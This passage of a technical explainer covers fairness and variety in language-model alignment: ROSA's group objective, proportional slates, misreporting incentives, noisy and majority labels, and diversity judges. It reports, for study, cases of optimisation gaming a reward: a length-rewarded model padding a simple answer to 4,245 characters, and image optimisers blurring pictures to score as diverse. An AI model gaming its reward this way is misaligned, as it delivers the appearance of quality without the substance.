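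With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, the gain was less consistent. When the model named colours for 1,000 simulated people, the lowest ratio was 0.09 with the paper's method and zero with DPO, so at least one colour still got less than a tenth of its share. The method's win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. In a test on general instructions, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences of the groups. For groups that liked different writing styles, the ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50, and the win rate fell by less than one percentage point. For groups that wanted different levels of expertise, the ratio rose only from 0.132 to 0.143.

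### Rewarding the best response in a group

Best-of-group training scores a group by its highest reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected score is pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n responses that are each correct with probability p. Its derivative with respect to p is n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For groups of eight, this is 3.8 when p is 0.1 but only 0.06 when p is 0.5. The derivative for ordinary training is always 1. Best-of-group training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, which can improve coverage of a benchmark.

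With a single reward function, though, one repeated answer can still be optimal, and averaging people's scores loses the information about where they disagree. In the opening example, the average points per person are 1.2 for A1, 1.0 for A2 and 0.8 for B. If these averages are the rewards, the best answer in both {A1, B} and {A1, A1} scores 1.2. If we instead take each person's maximum before averaging, {A1, B} scores 2 and {A1, A1} scores 1.2.

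### ROSA: a distribution over tastes

ROSA, the method of GX-Chen and colleagues, takes the maximum first. The name stands for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions". It replaces the single reward with a distribution over reward functions R, each of which can represent one kind of person. Its main version maximises

J(π) = E over groups of E over R of [ max R(x, yᵢ) ],

where the maximum runs over the n members of a group sampled independently from π. If each R gives one person's points, J is the average Chamberlin–Courant score of the groups that the policy produces.

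The gradient uses leave-one-out credit, averaged over the reward functions:

Aᵢ = E over R of [ max over all members − max over all members except i ].

Only a response that is strictly best for someone earns credit. In the opening example, the credits for different pairs are:

- In {A1, B}, A1 earns 0.6 · (2 − 0) = 1.2 and B earns 0.4 · (2 − 0) = 0.8.
- In {A1, A2}, A1 earns 0.6 · (2 − 1) = 0.6 and A2 earns 0.4 · (1 − 0) = 0.4.
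- In {A1, A1}, neither copy earns anything.

When answers are sampled in pairs, the best policy gives A1 with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and never gives A2. It averages 152 points per hundred people. The pair {A1, B} would score 200, but independent sampling produces two copies of the same answer in 52% of pairs, which lowers the average.

This result depends on how much people value their second choice. If A2 were worth 1.5 points to everyone instead of 1, the best policy for pairs would give A1 33% of the time, A2 48% and B 18%. So people's rankings alone don't determine whether the best policy includes a compromise.

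### What the optimum looks like

GX-Chen and colleagues prove their main result for m equally common tastes, each of which accepts one answer that no other taste accepts. For any group of two or more, the only optimal policy gives each answer a probability of 1/m. Equal shares are also optimal for other group scores, as long as each additional success under the same taste raises the score by less than the one before.

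ROSA also avoids the misranking that product bonuses can cause. In this setting, moving probability from an answer nobody accepts to one somebody accepts always raises the score.

When tastes are not equally common, the optimum depends on the group size. Suppose a share s of people accept only the first answer, the rest accept only the second, and the policy gives the first with probability p. A group fails the first kind of person only if all n members are the second answer, so

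J = s · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + (1 − s) · [1 − pⁿ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives s(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − s)pⁿ⁻¹. The odds of the first answer are therefore

p / (1 − p) = (s / (1 − s))^(1/(n − 1)).

When n = 2, the optimal policy gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who want it (p = s). Larger groups move the policy towards equal shares. If 80% of people want the first answer, the optimal policy for groups of five gives that answer about 59% of the time (p ≈ 0.59). At that rate, a group of five almost always contains the popular answer, so raising p further adds little.

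With more than two tastes, the optimal shares of answers for pairs no longer match the shares of people who want them. The table gives the optimal shares when 60% of people want one answer, 30% want another and 10% want a third.

| Group size | Answer wanted by 60% | By 30% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% |

Small groups leave out the smallest minority, and large ones give it more than its share, so group size affects fairness as well as the amount of computation. It also affects training speed, because the objective is nearly flat around the optimum when the group size is much larger than the number of tastes. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer than twice as many responses as tastes.

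### Experiments with ROSA

The first test used a small transformer that wrote sequences of integers. One reward function preferred numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other preferred the opposite parity. The two rewards always summed to zero, so ordinary policy-gradient training learned nothing, even with a diversity bonus. ROSA learned to produce each kind of sequence about half the time.

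A test with Gemma 2 2B used mathematics problems and four reward functions, each requiring a correct answer within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced responses of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced responses in all four ranges and solved as many problems. Correct answers were rewarded for their length, so the longer ones were not necessarily more useful. One response to a simple calculation reached 4,245 characters by repeating the solution several times and adding general remarks about complex numbers.

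In the third test, eight judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the correct solution, depending on the setup. ROSA was more accurate than ordinary training and two cautious ways of combining the judges' scores. It also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training data.

The objective does not guarantee that success, because it treats a mistaken judge like a person with a different taste. Suppose six judges agree on the right answer and the other two each name a different wrong one. For groups of eight outputs, the optimal policy gives the right answer only 44% of the time. The model may have done better because it could not predict which wrong answers the mistaken judges would name on new problems.

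GX-Chen and colleagues designed all these reward functions, so the experiments do not show how to learn a distribution of tastes from people. Pooled pairwise comparisons are not enough, since the two populations in the opening example have different best pairs. A developer could record which annotator made each comparison and fit a separate reward for each annotator or cluster of annotators, or ask each annotator to rank several responses. *Vector Policy Optimization*, which GX-Chen and colleagues show is a special case of their objective, uses random weights that create variety but do not estimate how many people hold each view.

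### When each user sees only one answer

Chamberlin–Courant and ROSA both assume that each person can choose a response from the group, but many chatbot users see only one. The table shows the average points per person that each policy in this section would give in the opening example.

| Policy | A1 / A2 / B | One answer, the 60% | One answer, the 40% | One answer, everyone | Best of two, everyone |
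|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100 / 0 / 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 43 / 29 / 29 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Random dictatorship, or ROSA with pairs | 60 / 0 / 40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.52 |
| ROSA with groups of five | 53 / 0 / 47 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.51 |

When users see only one answer, always giving A1 produces the highest average score, but the minority gets nothing from it. The proportional policy gives the 40% an average of 0.8 points and lowers everyone else's average by 0.8. A developer may accept this trade for fairness, but the best-of-group score is not a reason to accept it, because these users never see the second answer. If the model could detect which kind of user was asking, it could give each one their favourite answer.

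### Proportional slates

Another standard for fairness comes from committee elections. Suppose N people approve or reject statements, and a rule selects a slate of k statements. Justified representation requires that if at least N/k people all approve the same statement, the slate includes a statement that at least one of them approves.

This requirement is modest. For a slate of two, a group must make up half the population to have a claim, so the 40% who favour B have none. {A1, A2} therefore satisfies the condition, even if people approve only their first choice. For a slate of three, a third of the population is enough, so the slate must include B.

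*Generative Social Choice* (2023) applies this idea to opinions written in people's own words. A language model predicts how much each participant would agree with a new statement. It also writes statements intended to appeal to as many members of a given subset as possible, so it can propose common ground that no participant has written down. A voting rule then assembles the slate. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), describes using the earlier method to summarise the US population's views on chatbot personalisation in five statements. The procedure chooses the statements together rather than training the policy, so it avoids the repeats that independent sampling produces.

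Representation can also extend over many prompts. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) considers a developer who selects one response per prompt as a training target. If half the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious, choosing the most popular response for each prompt always favours the same half.

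Under their standard, proportional justified representation, a group is entitled to more winning responses the larger it is and the more prompts its members agree on. If a quarter of the annotators agree on twelve prompts, at least three of the winning responses must each be approved by at least one of them. Because annotators rank responses instead of approving them, the standard has to hold wherever the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls. In the opening example, the target could be A1 for six of ten similar prompts and B for the other four. This satisfies the standard whether people accept one, two or all three answers. Choosing A2 every time satisfies it only if people accept their second choice.

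Hazon and colleagues prove that such a sequence always exists if the line is at the same rank for every annotator and prompt, but finding it requires all the rankings in advance. If the line can differ between annotators, some sets of rankings allow no such sequence. In that case, a simple rule that lets individual annotators dictate the choices comes as close to the standard as any rule can. The work is theoretical and involves no model training. Even a proportional set of targets does not guarantee variety on each prompt, because a model might learn to give A1 on some topics and B on others.

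A representative panel of judges does not produce proportional outputs by itself. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects or weights raters to match the population's demographics, then trains on their preferences with RLHF. Even if the panel in the opening example reproduced the 60/40 split exactly, A1 would still get the highest reward.

### Incentives to misreport

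A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Strategyproofness often conflicts with proportionality. Suppose eight people vote on a slate of two statements. Three approve X and Y, three approve only X, and two approve only Z. A rule that gives as many people as possible a statement they approve chooses {X, Z}, which covers all eight. If the first three hide their approval of X, the rule chooses {X, Y}, because it covers six people according to the reported votes and any slate with Z covers five. The three then get both statements they approve, and the supporters of Z get none.

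Choosing the two statements with the most approvals removes this incentive, but it selects {X, Y} even when everyone is honest. To protect Z's supporters, a rule must favour people who would otherwise approve of nothing on the slate, which gives others a reason to pretend that they approve of nothing on it either.

Kim and colleagues' method reduces the gains from misreporting preferences but doesn't eliminate them. In the opening example, the 60% can report the ranking A1, B, A2 instead of their true ranking, A1, A2, B. Everyone then appears to prefer B to A2, so the ceiling for A2 falls to zero. The probability of A1 rises from 43% to 60%, the most this group can get under the method's bound. In the film experiment, the average gain from manipulation was 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning, and less than 0.001 under one version of their method.

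Random dictatorship is both proportional and strategyproof. It is strategyproof because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks that person, and then naming their true favourite is best for them. However, each person's favourite among all possible responses is difficult to find. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people can write their preferred response themselves. A model that imitates those responses perfectly gives each answer as often as people wrote it.

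## What does noise in comparisons do to set-level signals?

Honest judges can still produce misleading labels. Suppose a judge sees two groups of four pictures of software engineers, each from a different model, and picks the group with the more even balance of men and women. The label can mislead training for four reasons:

- The judge may miscount or click on the wrong group.
- The more balanced model may happen to draw four men.
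- Another judge may want the pictures to match the actual workforce and honestly prefer the other group.
- All the judges may share a taste, for example for familiar-looking pictures, that pulls every label in the same direction.

Averaging removes only the first two problems. More judgements cancel out slips, and more pictures from each model reduce the effect of chance. A larger panel gives a more precise measure of disagreement, but it removes neither the disagreement nor a taste that its members share.

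### When larger groups help

Suppose two sources produce responses whose quality scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the mean of the better source is 0.3 standard deviations higher. If a judge compares the average scores of k responses from each, the better source wins with probability

Φ(0.3 · √(k/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first column of results in the table gives this probability. The other columns each add one kind of error:

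- In the second, chance reverses 10% of the labels.
- In the third, the judge forms a single impression of each group, with a random error as large as the spread of the responses.
- In the fourth, all judges share a taste that adds 0.5 standard deviations to the worse source.

| Responses per group | Sampling chance only | 10% of labels reversed | One noisy impression per group | Shared taste for the worse source |
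|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% | 44% |
| 5 | 68% | 65% | 58% | 38% |
| 20 | 83% | 76% | 58% | 26% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% | 58% | 0% |

Larger groups reduce only the error that comes from sampling. Reversed labels limit accuracy to 90%, and a noisy overall impression limits it to 58%. If the judge scored each response separately, with independent errors, those errors would also average out. But with a shared taste, larger groups make the wrong choice more certain.

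Much of the benefit in the first column comes from looking at more responses rather than from comparing them as a group. If the judge made five separate comparisons of single responses and took the majority, the better source would win 65% of the time, close to the 68% it wins when the judge compares group averages.

Wang and colleagues make the general argument for groups. If one source has a higher mean than another, the probability that its total is higher approaches 1 as the groups grow. They say this probability "approximately" increases along the way, and it can in fact fall at first. Suppose one source always gives responses worth 1 point, and the other gives responses worth 0 points nine times out of ten and 9 points otherwise. The first has the higher mean, 1 against 0.9, and wins 90% of single comparisons. But it wins only 59% of comparisons between groups of five, because a single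 9-point response is enough for the other group to win.

### Correcting random reversals

Random label reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. If 90% of judges prefer one group to another and 10% of the labels are reversed at random, the observed share falls to 82%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this shrinks the difference between the two groups' rewards from 2.20 to 1.52.

If the developer knows the reversal rate ε, a corrected loss can undo this effect on average. Let m be the reward of the chosen group minus that of the rejected one, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the usual loss. The corrected version is

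[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

When labels are randomly reversed with probability ε = 0.1, the correction gives the loss on the recorded label a weight of 1.125 and the loss on the opposite label a weight of −0.125. Averaged over random reversals, the corrected loss equals the loss on the original labels. The correction works equally well for single responses and groups.

The correction has two drawbacks. The subtraction makes the estimate noisier, especially when ε is close to one half. The corrected loss on a single comparison also falls without limit as m grows, so training on a small dataset can push the rewards too far apart. The formula doesn't help with a shared taste, which favours the same kind of response every time.

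### The mDPO noise test

Wang and colleagues tested mDPO, the group version of DPO, on data with imperfect labels. Llama 3-70B and the smaller Llama 3-8B each wrote five responses to every prompt from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The larger model's group was always labeled as the chosen one, although some of its responses were worse than the smaller model's.

Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 3-8B base model on these data and found that both mDPO and mIPO beat their single-response versions. Larger groups generally did better, except that mIPO did not improve further at five responses. mDPO with groups of five also kept improving over several rounds of training on outputs from earlier rounds.

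To simulate labels without noise, the researchers then had GPT-4o compare groups of one, two and three responses in a fifth of the data. With these labels, groups had no clear advantage over single responses, although groups of two did slightly better. With the original labels, groups of two and three both beat single responses. Models trained on the original labels did worse than those trained on GPT-4o's labels, but the gap narrowed as the groups grew.

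The result supports using groups when one source is better on average but not every time. Extra responses alone cannot explain it, because the groups labeled by GPT-4o contained just as many. However, the experiment tested only one kind of noise. The larger model's group was always the chosen one, so no group labels were randomly reversed, and larger groups would not have fixed such reversals. GPT-4o was also the judge in the main tests on this benchmark, which may partly explain why its labels did well. The experiment also measured quality rather than variety.

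### What accurate group labels leave out

Accurate labels for single responses can be more useful than accurate labels for groups. Suppose two groups of five responses come from the same source, and a perfect judge picks the group with the higher average quality. A random response from the winning group is better than a random response from the losing group only 65% of the time. For groups of two the figure is 75%, and for single responses it is 100%.

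mDPO raises the probability of every member of the chosen group to the same extent, including the weak ones. When a judge can assess each response accurately, the group label therefore discards information. When the label records only the source, there is no such information to lose, and averaging helps. This may explain why the advantage disappeared with GPT-4o's labels. It need not always disappear, since GroupDPO's group losses beat single pairs even though a reward model had scored each response.

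### A shared taste for familiar text

The best-documented taste that annotators share is typicality bias, a preference for text that is more probable under a pretrained model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the evidence from the 2025 *Verbalized Sampling* paper, in which annotators tended to show this preference even between equally correct responses. A perfectly estimated reward would therefore still favour conventional answers, and collecting more preferences would not remove the bias.

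The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose the fitted reward is r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x), where u is the quality that the developer wants to reward and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x, y) / β).

Suppose a model answers "7" fifteen times as often as "2", and judges are otherwise indifferent between the digits. At α = 0.1, the judges choose "7" in 57% of comparisons, a preference that would be easy to miss in a small dataset. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, so training makes "7" 225 times as likely as "2". At β = 0.05, training makes it 3,375 times as likely.

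Comparing groups by their average appeal leaves this bias in place. A judge who looks for variety can counteract it, but only if they value variety more than familiarity. A reward calculated from a target distribution, such as the witness advantage, avoids it because no one has to say which text they prefer. But a separate quality reward can bring the bias back.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, does not have this systematic bias towards conventional answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it can leave a model less or more varied than the data, depending on the model and the dataset. This suggests that writing examples and comparing responses can affect variety differently, even if the people doing each have the same tastes.

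### Judging balance from a few responses

Variety is especially hard to judge in small groups. Suppose one model draws men and women equally often and another draws men 70% of the time. A perfect judge compares a group from each model, both the same size, and picks the more evenly split one. The table shows how often the first model wins, loses or ties.

| Pictures per group | Right | Wrong | Tied |
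|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| 8 | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| 16 | 71% | 15% | 14% |

With four pictures per group, the judge picks the balanced model less than half the time. Even without ties, 36% of the labels favour the skewed model. The judge reads the pictures correctly, but a balanced model will, by chance, draw four people of the same gender in one group out of eight.

Many comparisons can reduce this error, but voting on small groups uses the pictures inefficiently. With 64 pictures from each model, a judge could compare sixteen pairs of four-picture groups and take the majority, which would be right about 77% of the time. Comparing the gender totals across each model's 64 pictures would be right about 98% of the time. The vote is less accurate because the judge ignores which gender was more common in each group. A skewed model's groups usually lean towards men, while a balanced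 model's uneven groups lean either way and cancel out in the total.

In reinforcement learning, random variation between sampled groups makes the training signal noisier but doesn't necessarily bias it. An unbiased policy gradient for a group score, like the one Poly-EPO estimates, is correct on average even though individual groups are unrepresentative. A developer who uses a few small groups to decide which model is more balanced may choose the wrong one, because the errors may not average out over so few groups.

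### How well people agree about variety

People can judge which set of pictures is more varied, but they need to know which differences count. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten combinations of an object and an attribute, such as chairs and their material. In some sets the attribute varied and the object stayed the same, and in others it was the reverse. The researchers knew which set should count as more varied in the attribute and checked how often experts agreed.

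| Instructions | Sets of four | Sets of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Attribute named | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Attribute named, and count its values first | | 77.9% |

Without a named attribute, accuracy was no better than chance. With one, it was high for sets of four but fell for sets of eight, probably because eight pictures are harder to take in at once. Counting first mostly prevented this drop. The low scores without an attribute partly reflect the ambiguity of the question, since someone who sees eight different objects may reasonably call the set varied. Similarly, if two judges were asked to choose the more varied set of engineers, one could consider gender and the other the office furniture.

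Some of the remaining errors may be errors in the answer key. One set that was meant to be varied showed chairs made from materials such as metal, iron and aluminium, but every annotator counted only three or four kinds. Albuquerque and colleagues inspected the chairs and found that they did look alike.

The main study used the version with counting to compare five image generators on 86 combinations of object and attribute. Five people rated each pair of eight-picture sets, and the study collected 24,591 annotations. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters (1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance), was above 0.8 for every pair of models.

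This is strong agreement, but it does not rule out a shared taste, because people with the same bias also agree. It also doesn't remove the random variation in which pictures a model produced. The researchers made ten sets of eight for each prompt from 20 pictures, so each picture appeared in four sets on average. Ten comparisons of these overlapping sets contain less information than ten comparisons of sets that share no pictures.

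Studies that ask about variety in general report how often one method wins rather than how often judges agree. Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (*Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, 2025) selected varied sets of four pictures from a larger pool and asked three people to compare each set with one from another method. Their sets won 53% to 88% of the judgements, depending on the model and the rival method. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (*It's Never Too Late*, 2026) adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts. They collected ten votes for each pair of picture grids, and their method won on 66% to 91% of 80 prompts. A win rate near 50% could mean that the judges were guessing, or that they agreed about each pair but each method won about half the pairs.

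### Errors of automatic judges

Automatic judges are cheaper than people, but their errors are often systematic. Albuquerque and colleagues compared human judgements with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures in a set from their similarities. With the best embeddings, the score matched people's judgements about 65% of the time, and 80% for pairs of models that differed more. When two policies are similarly varied, as they are likely to be at nearby steps of training, a reward based on such a score would often misjudge which is more varied.

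When Harrington and colleagues used a program to search for pictures that scored well on DreamSim, a perceptual distance, the program sometimes blurred a picture to make it count as different. A measure based on colours encouraged plain backgrounds. In their user study, people preferred sets optimised with the determinant or the Vendi score to sets optimised with average pairwise distance. Harrington and colleagues explain that making a single picture very different can raise the average distance, but is not enough to maximise the other two scores.

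Judge models that sort text into clusters can make similar errors. The classifier in NoveltyBench disagreed with human labels on 21% to 29% of held-out pairs. Suppose such a classifier separates 21% of equivalent pairs and joins 21% of different pairs. The average measured distance would then be 0.21 in a group of equivalent responses and 0.79 in a group of completely different ones. The more diverse group still scores higher on average, but the gap between the two groups shrinks to 58% of its true size.

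Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If a judge treats every change of wording as a new idea, training will reward rewording, and averaging over more pairs or larger groups will only make that reward more consistent. When one model clusters a whole group in a single call, as in Poly-EPO, one wrong merge can change the scores of many subsets. The judge's agreement with people should therefore be checked again during training, using the responses the policy has learned to produce.

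### When noise carries information

Randomness in people's choices can reveal how strongly they prefer one response to another. If everyone consistently picks the response they like better, a slight preference produces the same label as a strong one. In the Bradley–Terry model, choices are nearly even when the preference is slight and nearly unanimous when it is strong. If people have identical tastes, a response chosen 55% of the time has a reward 0.20 higher than the alternative, and one chosen 95% of the time has a reward 2.94 higher.

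When people differ, the shares are harder to interpret. Let each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the probability that they prefer y to z be σ(η(r(y) − r(z))). People choose at random when η = 0 and more consistently as η grows.

Suppose η = 5. In one population, 30% value y 0.8 more than z, and 70% value z 0.2 more than y. About 48% choose y, although y's average reward is 0.10 higher than z's. In another population, everyone values z about 0.014 more than y, which also leads about 48% to choose y. The vote shares are the same, but the first population is better off with y and the second with z.

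Distortion measures how much average reward can be lost to this ambiguity. It is the ratio of the highest average reward any policy could achieve to the average reward of the chosen policy, in the worst case over all individual rewards that could have produced the observed shares. A distortion of 3 means that the best policy's average reward could be up to three times that of the chosen policy.

Halpern and colleagues present the following bounds by Gölz and colleagues for large η, when each person makes only one comparison.

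| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Reward learning without a KL penalty | At least about η, at most a constant times η² |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Any method that uses these comparisons | At least about η/2 |

No method can do much better than Nash learning, which trains a policy to be preferred at least half the time against any opponent. All the bounds rise with η, so the guarantees weaken as people's choices become more consistent.

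An example with two responses, A and B, shows where η/2 comes from. At η = 20, suppose 10% of people give B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, while the other 90% give A a reward of 0.011 and B a reward of 0. The first group almost always chooses B. The second group is nearly indifferent and chooses A about 56% of the time, so the overall vote is almost even. If A wins by a fraction of a per cent, reward learning and Nash learning both choose it, even though B's average reward is 0.1 and A's is about 0.01. That is a ratio of about 10, or η/2. At η = 40, the ratio could be about 20 with a nearly even vote.

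Nash learning with a KL penalty keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the reference policy. However, Gölz and colleagues' results concern single responses and do not automatically extend to groups, even if people compare whole groups, because sampling responses independently limits which groups a policy can produce.

### What majority labels discard

Replacing each split vote with the majority's choice removes information about how strong the preference is. In the example with η = 20, B could be much better than A even though A narrowly won the vote. If 90% of the same kind of population had chosen A, A would have been the better response. Both votes get the same majority label, A.

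Majority labels can also reduce variety. Suppose 55% of judges prefer response y to response z. The fitted reward difference is 0.20, so at β = 0.1 training makes y about 7.4 times as likely relative to z as it was in the reference policy. If every comparison instead records y as the winner, no finite reward difference minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. The difference keeps growing until some other part of training stops it, and z may almost disappear from the outputs.

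Majority labels can also exaggerate preferences between groups of outputs. If 55% of raters prefer an even split of men and women and 45% prefer one that matches the workforce, majority labels turn a close disagreement into a one-sided training signal. Keeping the original percentages avoids this, but does not settle which target is right.

### Why a second comparison helps

A single comparison from each judge cannot distinguish indifference from opposing preferences. Suppose half of all judges choose A over B. The judges may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. A group containing both answers would be valuable to judges with strong preferences, because each could find their favourite, but it would add nothing for indifferent judges.

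Asking each person twice can separate the two cases. Indifferent people give the same answer twice about half the time, while people who choose their favourite 98% of the time do so about 96% of the time. Repeating the exact question may overstate consistency if people remember their first answer, so the second question can instead be a different comparison that depends on the same feature.

Halpern and colleagues describe two theoretical studies, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, in which responses have known features and people differ in how much they value each one. One comparison per person is not enough to choose responses by a standard that protects people who would otherwise do badly, but under mild conditions, two are enough to identify how common each kind of taste is.

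The distinction matters when a developer cares about more than the average reward. Suppose response y gives everyone a reward of 2, while response z gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, so both average 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards, is higher for y because 2 · 2 is greater than 3 · 1. A developer can't make this choice from pooled votes that don't record who prefers what.

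Other kinds of feedback can reveal similar information. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, asking people to choose the best of three responses can identify their tastes almost completely. The time a person takes to answer can also indicate how strong their preference is. These results, too, are about single responses, but a distribution of tastes learned this way could supply the reward functions that ROSA needs to train on groups.
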